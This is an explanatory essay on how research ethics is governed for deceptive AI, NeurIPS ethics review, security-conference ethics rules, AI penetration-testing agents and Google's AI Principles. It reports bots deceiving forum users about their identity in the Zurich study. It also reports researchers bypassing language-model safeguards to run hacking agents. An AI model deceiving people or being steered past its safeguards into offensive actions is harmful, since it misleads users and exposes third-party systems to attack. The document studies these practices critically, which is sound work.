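The EU's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems but exempts research. To fill this gap, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A system counts as deceptive if it gets someone to accept something false but does not itself operate as though it were true, so the scheme does not cover honest persuasion.

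Evaluators score a project from 1 to 4 on how many ethical principles it could compromise, how severe the harm could be, how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the project's level, whatever the researchers intend. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical research | Main safeguards added |
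|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bluffing in a simple game, with no lasting effects | Ethics approval, consent where applicable, documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded setting, with recoverable harm | Controlled access to code, less detail in publications |
| 3 | Deception that could do lasting harm or affect a whole platform | Registration, a named responsible researcher, methods of detection, outside review before publication |
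| 4 | Deception built to evade detection, or irreversible harm | Notice to a regulator, independent security audit, redaction |

Starace and colleagues do not grade the Zurich study, but one of their eight examples is similar. Cicero, Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy, played against 82 people who had not been explicitly told about it. Starace and colleagues rated this level 2, largely because the harm stayed inside a game. The Zurich bots lied about who they were on a real platform, and effects on a community or platform are level 3 in the scheme, so the study would be at level 3 or above.

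Level 3 would have improved the project by requiring the researchers to produce ways of detecting AI manipulation. They urged platforms to develop such methods, but their draft offers none. Level 3 probably would not have protected the people on the forum, though, because the additional outside review comes before publication, by which time the bots would already have deceived them. The earlier checks are ethics approval, which the researchers said they had, and consent "where applicable", which they could have argued did not apply.

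The scheme is also voluntary. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards are only recommendations unless existing oversight bodies adopt them, and they suggest that funders and conferences use the levels. In a case like Zurich's, a funder would have to require outside review before the researchers posted any comments.

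## The code of ethics and ethics review at NeurIPS

The Zurich researchers knew the forum's rules and broke them anyway. A written code of ethics relies on people following it, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether they do in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The code they tested belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that has had one since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions.

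In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cheated on emissions tests.

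The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. But this is weaker evidence against codes than it might seem:

- The groups were small. In a situation about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not. That gap could be chance, but a study of this size would miss anything except a large effect.
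- The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line reminder.
- In some situations there was little to improve. Of the 63 students, 59 would stay late at the office rather than copy company data to a personal drive.
- Participants reported what they would do, with no manager pressing them and no penalty for breaking the code.

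Earlier research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no effect, one of which was the study of business students whose design they adapted. In their own data, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would build the cheating software, while students who did not mention the story were more willing. A concrete scandal may therefore teach people more than a list of principles, although students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

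Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 AI ethics documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, though the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and argued that AI ethics lacks mechanisms to enforce its principles.

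An academic conference could help enforce ethics guidelines, because researchers want it to publish their work. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest in machine learning. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), its main track received 21,575 papers that year and accepted about a quarter of them.

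### From impact statements to a code

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a "broader impact" section in every paper, covering good and bad consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to think about "potential nefarious uses" of their work. Reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper because of that section alone, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*.

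*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to them, and about 10% did. Half of the statements were no longer than 138 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. That paper discussed misuse in detail, and some of its authors mainly contributed analysis of such issues. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on their statement.

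Misuse came up less often than the organisers' reasons for the requirement would suggest. The word "malicious" occurred 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it. "Surveillance" occurred 79 times, compared with 403 for "privacy" and 238 for "medical". The share of statements that discussed misuse may be higher than 6%, because authors can describe it in other words. The statements also used more synonyms for "positive" than for "negative", although Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure of what authors discussed.

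NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year, whereas some computer security conferences require a separate section on ethics. The 2021 chairs said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Authors must say whether they have discussed negative impacts, but they can answer no. Any discussion in the main text counts towards the page limit, so it leaves less space for the results.

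After this change, only 32.9% of accepted papers discussed societal impact, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). The researchers read a random sample of 231 of these discussions, which gives a better estimate of how often authors considered misuse than counting words does. In 14% of the sample, authors mentioned malicious or adversarial users, such as people who might make deepfakes. That would be roughly 5% of all accepted papers. Authors warned about improper applications in 18% of the sample. Some of these warnings also concerned misuse, and the two groups may overlap.

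Only 11% of the papers in the sample proposed a mitigation for the harms they mentioned, and five (2.2%) had implemented one. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), a survey of researchers in language technology, 31.8% said they took no steps to prevent misuse of their work.

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The current version, included in the conference's handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), has a few outright prohibitions. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. Under the Code, researchers should consider or communicate the risk of most other kinds of misuse.

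The weapons rule depends on a project's primary goal, so it would probably not exclude a general method for tracking people in video, even if a defence ministry had paid for it. The rule on release is more relevant to the toxicity project. Under the Code, models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as a code of conduct that users must follow to get access. But every paper should also come with enough information to reproduce its results, which can include the trained parameters. The toxicity team would have to work out for itself how to do both.

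The checklist now includes a question on whether the research conforms with the Code "in every respect". It also suggests mitigations, including gated release and ways to monitor misuse. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a paper on debates among language models, gives a fairly thorough answer. The researchers had developed tests designed to talk models into wrong answers, and they refer readers to a discussion of possible misuse and a gated release of their materials. Authors can also answer "N/A", which according to the form means that they have not reviewed the Code.

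The handbook tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harm. This is sensible, since authors would learn to hide risks if honesty counted against them. It also means that NeurIPS needs another process to deal with authors who admit a serious problem and do nothing about it.

### How ethics review works in 2026

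A paper enters ethics review when one of its ordinary reviewers, or the area chair who oversees them, flags a possible violation of the Code. Volunteer ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them, and the authors can reply. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled most of this work for 6 to 20 July, followed by an emergency period until 13 August, and asked each volunteer to review up to five papers.

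The ethics reviewers advise the programme committee but cannot reject a paper themselves. Only the committee, which consists of the ordinary reviewers, the area chairs and the programme chairs, decides what to publish. NeurIPS says that ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process" and that the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the Code only in rare situations. When this has happened, the conference has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

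The penalties in the Code are much harsher. NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions or impose sanctions at future conferences. It reserves the right to investigate at any time, even after the conference. But the chairs' reports on ethics review from 2021 to 2023 describe no case in which it did any of this.

There are reasons to keep the process mild. Volunteers who have two weeks to review five papers cannot investigate a laboratory, and some researchers work in countries where institutional review boards are hard to access. Reviewers might also hesitate to flag a paper if a flag amounted to an accusation. For similar reasons, NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and when a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects people from unfair suspicion but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the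 committee handles the worst cases.

### Papers flagged and papers rejected

The most complete records are from the first two years. In 2020 the conference sent flagged papers to ethics advisers only if they also had strong technical reviews, and 13 papers met both conditions. According to the programme chairs, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), NeurIPS rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

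In 2021 NeurIPS aimed to give every flagged paper an ethics review, whatever its technical merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports eight conditional acceptances, all of which became full acceptances. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. The separate datasets and benchmarks track rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds.

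| Year | Main-track submissions | Main-track papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Main-track rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to advisers | – | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 105 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | 128 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 396 | Not reported |

The higher figure for 2022 comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). NeurIPS (2023) gave the lower figure without explaining the difference. Luccioni and colleagues also say that the ethics chairs considered the concerns about four papers in the datasets track serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but they don't say what the track's chairs decided. The 2023 report gives no outcomes.

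NeurIPS does not appear to have published ethics-review figures for any later year. The programme chairs' 2025 report does not mention ethics review, but it does mention 11 cases in which NeurIPS reversed its decision on a paper because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. That is nearly twice the six ethics rejections the chairs reported for 2020 and 2021 across both tracks, so the conference is willing to punish people when its own operations are at stake.

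Other organisers have reported outcomes. The ethics chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, give a breakdown in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. The committee found major issues in 27 and recommended rejecting four more.

Few rejections could mean that few papers are dangerous or that reviewers miss the dangerous ones. A 2021 experiment suggests that they miss a lot. To study the consistency of its decisions, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, but only three were flagged in both.

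Some of these flags were mistakes. In about 35% of the papers with two ethics reviews that year, neither ethics reviewer saw an ethical issue. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found some on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

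It is also unclear how much of this work concerns misuse. The closest category on the review form is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which includes human-rights concerns. Reviewers chose it for 52 papers in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023. The chairs do not say how many of these papers were open to misuse or what happened to them.

### Does ethics review come too late?

By the time a reviewer flags a paper, its authors have usually collected their data, built their system and run most of their experiments. They may also have posted a preprint, which NeurIPS allows them to do under their own names, though it tells reviewers not to look for preprints. Rejecting a paper does not remove the preprint, and the authors can submit the same project to another conference.

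In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors do after reviewers flag their paper for ethics and it is rejected or withdrawn. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, because it releases all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They identified 446 later versions of such papers and compared them with the earlier versions by hand.

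In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or restrictions on who could get the data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

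The remaining 83% probably includes many papers that did not need to change. A single reviewer can flag a paper at ICLR by ticking a box. If these reviewers make as many mistakes as those at NeurIPS did in 2021, perhaps a third of the papers had nothing to fix. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a review could have. But some of the 17% may have changed for unrelated reasons.

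Late review can still work if somebody checks the result. In 2021, all eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted were published there after their authors satisfied the chairs. Liu and colleagues note that nobody checked before acceptance whether other authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations. Conditional acceptance can make authors replace a dataset or restrict access to their code, but it comes too late to change what they decided to build.

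The main reply to the timing argument is that ethics review can influence a project before anyone reviews it. Researchers who expect questions about consent or misuse may plan their next project differently. If so, counting rejections would understate the benefits of ethics review.

The most promising figures for this view come from the datasets track, where NeurIPS reported that the share of flagged papers fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The ethics chairs believed that this and the lower overall flag rate showed researchers taking ethics more seriously. But the 25% is based on 112 flagged papers in 2022, whereas that year's chairs had counted 81, which would make it 18%. Submissions to the track also more than doubled between the two years, so many of the authors and reviewers may have been different people. And reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that a lower flag rate is hard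 to interpret.

There is some evidence that ethics review at NeurIPS influenced other institutions. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited it as an impetus for their own internal reviews, which can reach projects much earlier. The founders of Stanford's review, which takes place before funding, give a different origin for it, so NeurIPS may have encouraged the idea without being its source.

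Individual researchers give less support to the idea. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. Three people cannot represent the field, and all three discussed papers they had already written, so the interviews provide little evidence of how they choose new projects.

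The prospect of ethics review probably influences researchers most when they can check specific rules in advance. For instance, NeurIPS keeps a list of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, which researchers can consult before training a model. It is much harder for them to plan for a request to consider foreseeable misuse, especially when other reviewers might not raise the issue at all. So the prospect of review has probably changed how people document and source their data more than what they choose to build, though nobody has measured either effect well.

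Nishi and colleagues make three recommendations. Authors would have to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper, and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. Conferences could require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments. They could also match reviewers more closely to a paper's field, because authors tend to ignore criticism they see as a misunderstanding.

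Disclosing earlier flags would take little effort, and it should be possible to enforce, at least in part, because ICLR and NeurIPS both run their reviews on OpenReview. The main risk is that a mistaken flag would stay with a paper from one conference to the next, so an independent ethics reviewer would need to be able to dismiss it. An early ethics submission would address the timing problem directly, but it could add more than 20,000 submissions a year at a conference that already struggles to find experienced reviewers. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its review process each year. It could try early ethics review on a random sample of volunteers and compare what they go on to build and release with the work of volunteers who did not get it.

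## Required ethics sections at computer security conferences

In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, began requiring papers to include an ethics section and, unlike NeurIPS, rejected those without one. It kept the rule for 2026 but has made the section optional for 2027.

Security researchers had to think about misuse long before language models existed, because attacking systems is part of their job. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, so that the company can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Academics do much the same to software that millions of people use, and then publish the method. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that such work can help malicious actors by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities.

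### The Menlo Report and vulnerability disclosure

The field's best-known ethical guidance came out of a dispute about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Around 2009, network researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate a botnet to study it, since the computers belonged to people who had agreed to nothing. The debate led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It has four principles:

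- Respect for persons: researchers should respect people's rights, including the right to informed consent.
- Beneficence: they should weigh the harms of their work against its benefits, and reduce the harms.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly on different groups.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should obey the law and be open about what they do.

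These principles are broad, but security researchers also have a much more specific practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX explains that publishing before a repair exposes users, but that an attacker might also discover a flaw that researchers keep secret. It therefore expects researchers to report flaws as soon as they find them. If a flaw affects many organisations, researchers can go through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

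Disclosure works because the owner of a flawed product can fix it. It does little to limit the misuse of a tool that automates well-known attacks on many kinds of system, because no single owner can fix all of those systems.

### What prompted the conference rules

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced the history of ethics rules at the four top-ranked security conferences using 99 calls for papers and 20 interviews. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in a single sentence of its 2013 call, and the other three conferences had followed by 2017.

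Two controversies added to the pressure on conferences to address ethics. Encore, a 2015 paper, measured internet censorship in a way that critics thought could endanger users in repressive countries. Researchers at the University of Minnesota later deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without the consent of its maintainers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted their paper, "Hypocrite Commits", in 2021. In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees, which advise the chairs on papers that reviewers have flagged, much as at NeurIPS.

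The conferences had also become too large for informal checks. In the 2000s, a programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every paper, but Hantke and colleagues report that submissions have more than doubled since 2020 alone.

In both controversies, the research itself put people at risk or deceived them, without anyone misusing the results. This may be why the rules are most detailed on human participants, experiments on live systems and disclosure, and less detailed on how others might misuse a published tool.

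### The rules for 2026

For 2026, USENIX required an ethics appendix even from authors who saw no problem with their work. By default, authors had to identify everyone the research might affect, list the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. The call for papers *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* also required a separate ethics section, but authors with nothing to discuss could write "None".

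In its *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS required an ethics section only for papers that raised ethical concerns and referred authors to the USENIX policy for details. NDSS made the section optional. IEEE Euro S&P and ACM ASIACCS each covered ethics in a few sentences of their *Call for Papers* and did not ask for a section.

| Conference | Ethics section | Harm analysis | Mitigations | Misuse by others | Power to reject |
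|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Authors list mitigated and unmitigated harms | Guidance with examples | Yes, even before review |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but may read "None" | Only for vulnerabilities, human subjects and sensitive data | In the same cases | Not named | Yes |
| IEEE Euro S&P | Not required | Required in the paper's body | Authors must "address" harms | Not named | Yes |
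| ACM CCS | Required if concerns arise | Risks against benefits, if concerns arise | Steps to minimise harm, if concerns arise | Through the USENIX policy | Yes, even before review |
| NDSS | Optional | Required | Authors must "address" consequences | Not named | Yes |
| ACM ASIACCS | Not required | Evidence that authors considered the concerns | Not specified | Not named | Yes |

All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none specifically requires authors to say how they will prevent misuse. A strict reviewer could read that duty into the rules of NDSS and IEEE Euro S&P, which cover the consequences of publication. USENIX comes closest to requiring it. In its guidelines, USENIX points out that adversaries as well as defenders could use faster methods of finding vulnerabilities, and tells authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish. USENIX also calls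 it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then document how others might avoid it.

According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security rejected over 20% of papers in the first submission cycle for 2025, mainly because they lacked the required ethics section. NeurIPS has never reported ethics rejections on a similar scale. But a chair can easily spot a missing section, so these rejections are evidence that the conference enforced its formatting rules, not that it stopped dangerous work.

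More than half of the 20 interviewees said that ethics sections helped them think about their research. But two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write theirs, and a programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement. The best argument for keeping it is that the papers with the worst problems often come from people who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and who are therefore unlikely to write an ethics section voluntarily.

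Hantke and colleagues recommended keeping the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions, but under USENIX's rules for 2027 it is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". Reviewers will still assess ethics and can recommend rejection. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. That is a reasonable use of reviewers' time if they can recognise those risks without the authors' help.

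Authors must still include a separate appendix on open science, explaining how to obtain their code and data or why they cannot provide them. So researchers who build a hacking tool must now explain a decision to withhold it, but not a decision to release it.

### An audit of AI agents for penetration testing

AI agents that carry out penetration tests are a good case for examining these rules, because anyone who obtains one can use it against a target that never agreed to be tested. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present such agents.

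They found 35 of the papers by screening 215 results from Scopus, a database of academic literature. To catch work available only as preprints, they also screened 186 papers that cite two early studies in the field, one of which was their own, and added 19 more. Each paper had to present a working system in which a language model chose and carried out offensive actions. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and threat reports from industry.

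Happe and Cito then coded each paper on eleven points, which they derived from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules:

- whether it has an ethics section, names the people affected, weighs harms against benefits, recognises dual use and considers what future models could do with the system;
- whether the researchers protected their experiment, consulted an ethics board where appropriate, disclosed new vulnerabilities and told AI companies about any safeguards they had bypassed;
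- whether they released their code, and whether they advised defenders on how to protect themselves.

Every paper named somebody who would benefit, and 72% cited the shortage of penetration testers or the view that security should be available to more people. But only 44% discussed both positive and negative effects, and 7% explicitly weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead. Two papers acknowledged that better models would make their own systems easier to abuse.

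The researchers were much more careful about their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described controls that protected the experiment, such as isolating the agent from other computers or having a person confirm its actions. These controls can prevent accidents, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

Misuse was mentioned in 31 papers (57%), but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of mitigation as concrete: restricting access to the system for security reasons, disclosing vulnerabilities or bypassed safeguards, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. They did not count general advice on securing a network.

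The two percentages cover all 54 papers, so they don't show what happened when researchers knew about the risk. That requires looking only at the 31 papers that recognised it:

| Papers that recognised misuse | Total | Concrete countermeasure | General advice only | No countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code or prompts | 19 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Did not report releasing either | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
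| All | 31 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Fifteen of the 31 papers (48%) reported no countermeasure, and 24 (77%) reported no concrete one. Researchers who recognised misuse gave defenders at least general advice more often than those who did not, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also reported concrete measures more often (23% compared with 4%), but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance.

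In the whole sample, 21 papers (39%) came with public source code, and another six printed their agent's prompts. Four said they withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons, and 23 did not mention availability. Some of those 23 may have withheld their code to prevent misuse without saying so. Even if all of them did, eight of the 31 papers that recognised the risk released their code or prompts without offering anything to help defenders.

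In nine papers, the researchers bypassed a commercial or open model's safeguards to get it to follow their instructions, and none reported telling the model's provider. Both of the early studies that Happe and Cito started from had also done this. Coordinated disclosure would make sense here because the provider can improve the safeguard. Researchers apparently don't see a bypassed safeguard as the same kind of flaw as one in a browser, which they would never publish without warning the browser's maker.

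### What a second audit would need to show

The audit measures what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did. A team could have alerted an AI company privately or delayed its release without saying so in the paper, so Happe and Cito call an absence a reporting gap, not misconduct. Happe did the main coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements. This helps catch mistakes, but whether a mitigation counts as "concrete" still depends heavily on Happe and Cito's definition.

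Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules, and many appeared at smaller conferences or only as preprints, where those rules would not have applied. The audit therefore provides a baseline but can't show that the rules failed.

Happe and Cito suspect the rules will change usual practice less than their supporters hope. Research on an agent that attacks an isolated test network usually needs no ethics board review, and if the agent only repeats known attacks, there is no new vulnerability to disclose. Its creators could meet most of the remaining requirements by listing who might be harmed. Happe and Cito propose that conferences explicitly ask about release conditions and advice for defenders.

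A second audit would have to find a clear rise in concrete mitigations among papers that recognise the danger to show that the rules reduce the risk of misuse. Finding ethics sections in nearly every paper would show only that authors follow formatting rules. Detecting a doubling from 23% would take roughly 65 papers that recognise the danger in each group, about twice as many as this audit had. The auditors would also need to check the code repositories, since authors can promise restricted access and then publish the code anyway, and ask AI companies which bypasses researchers had reported to them.

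USENIX Security required an ethics section in papers from 2025 and 2026 but dropped the requirement for 2027. Because the conference and many of its reviewers remain the same, papers from before and after the change can be compared. If concrete mitigations become rarer in 2027, the requirement probably did some good. There may be too few papers on hacking agents for this comparison, so it would have to include other offensive research.

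### Should researchers release the code?

The case for open release is strong in security. Defenders need to test their systems with attackers' methods, and many can't afford to hire specialists. Other researchers need the code to check the results. For these reasons, IEEE Euro S&P expects authors to release their materials under an open-source licence by default, and USENIX warned that for 2026 it would reject even accepted papers whose authors withheld them without a satisfactory reason.

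*AutoPenBench* (2024), a set of tests for hacking agents, gives a typical defence of release. It argues that automated testing would help developers find vulnerabilities before their software goes into use. It also argues that the benchmark poses no risk beyond existing attack tools, because it relies on simple exercises and on known vulnerabilities that already had ready-made tools. The paper also found that AI agents on their own could hardly solve basic exercises.

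That last reason is now out of date. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which Happe and Cito wrote with Wachter, cites a news report that attackers used an AI agent to automate an attack on Thailand's finance ministry. It also cites a penetration-testing agent that Amazon made generally available in March 2026, which lets some defenders buy this kind of testing without downloading research code.

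Critics of open release argue that an agent differs from an ordinary attack tool because it improves without further work by its creators. Someone can connect code from 2024 to a much stronger model from 2026. An honest risk assessment made at publication can therefore be wrong two years later. This argument is weaker for benchmarks, which measure agents but don't attack anything. It is also weaker where a company runs the underlying model and can screen requests or limit who may use its hacking abilities. Happe and Cito point out, however, that someone must then decide which defenders deserve access.

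Under the 2027 rules, USENIX lets authors give their code to reviewers in confidence and state which parts they will not make public, including because of "adversarial risk". Reviewers can then check that an agent works before the conference accepts the paper, even if some of its code is never made public. Other researchers would still need a way to request that code, and someone would have to vet their requests for years after the conference. That effort seems worthwhile for an agent that can attack real networks, but probably not for a benchmark of old, well-documented vulnerabilities.

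## Google's AI Principles from 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. In April 2026, it signed a contract that reportedly lets the US military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

### Project Maven and the pledges of 2018

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Management at first defended the contract but then decided not to renew it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

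Google published its AI Principles about a week after that decision. Most of them were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, but a section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out four kinds of technology:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
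- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The Principles did not rule out military customers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote at the time that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The words "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose tools. A language model that can help an analyst choose targets can also process payroll, so Google could have argued that selling one to the Pentagon was consistent with the pledge.

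DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had made stronger promises. Former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Google bought it on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Internal reviews and the outside council

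Google set up a review process to apply the Principles. A small team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company gave advice, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. By the end of 2018 Google had reported more than 100 reviews and held back a general-purpose face-recognition service. It had also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. Google also lacked some certifications for that contract, so the Principles may not have been the only reason. Still, the pledges seem to have influenced some of Google's decisions while management supported them.

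All of these reviewers worked for Google. In March 2019 the company announced an eight-member outside advisory council. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. One of the other members resigned. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

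The council could only have given advice, so it might not have changed much, but it would have given people outside Google a formal role in applying the Principles. Employee protest, which had helped produce the weapons pledge a year earlier, helped end the council. Google does not appear to have created anything similar since.

### Why Google removed the pledges

On 4 February 2025, Google revised its Principles and removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the update in a blog post, which Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national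 security.

Hassabis and Manyika's argument has some merit. The old pledge would have kept Google from building weapons for a democracy under invasion, which many people would consider a good use of its technology. But Google could already work with democratic governments in other ways. In December 2022, while the pledges were in force, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. The argument might justify a narrower ban on weapons, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop the ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

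According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and Hassabis has told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner objects that this test is not a principle, because a principle would bind Google even when breaking it looked worthwhile. Violations of a balancing test are also much harder to show than violations of a ban. Nobody could hold Google to the pledges, because it had not made them to anyone in particular.

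### The classified contract of April 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Turner gives the deadline as 8 July.

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Pichai in an open letter to refuse all classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. At 4 p.m. that day, Google signed a deal with the Pentagon to allow AI in classified military work (Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)).

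Google has not published the contract. The terms come from The Information, a technology news site, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" rests on one anonymous source. But a Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg that there was a deal, and a source told Axios, for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that it covered "all lawful use". The reported terms are as follows:

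- **Weapons and surveillance:** unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", the parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the US. They also describe it as "not intended for" either purpose. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the fullest wording, which includes target selection under autonomous weapons.
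- **Veto:** Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.
- **Safety settings:** Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

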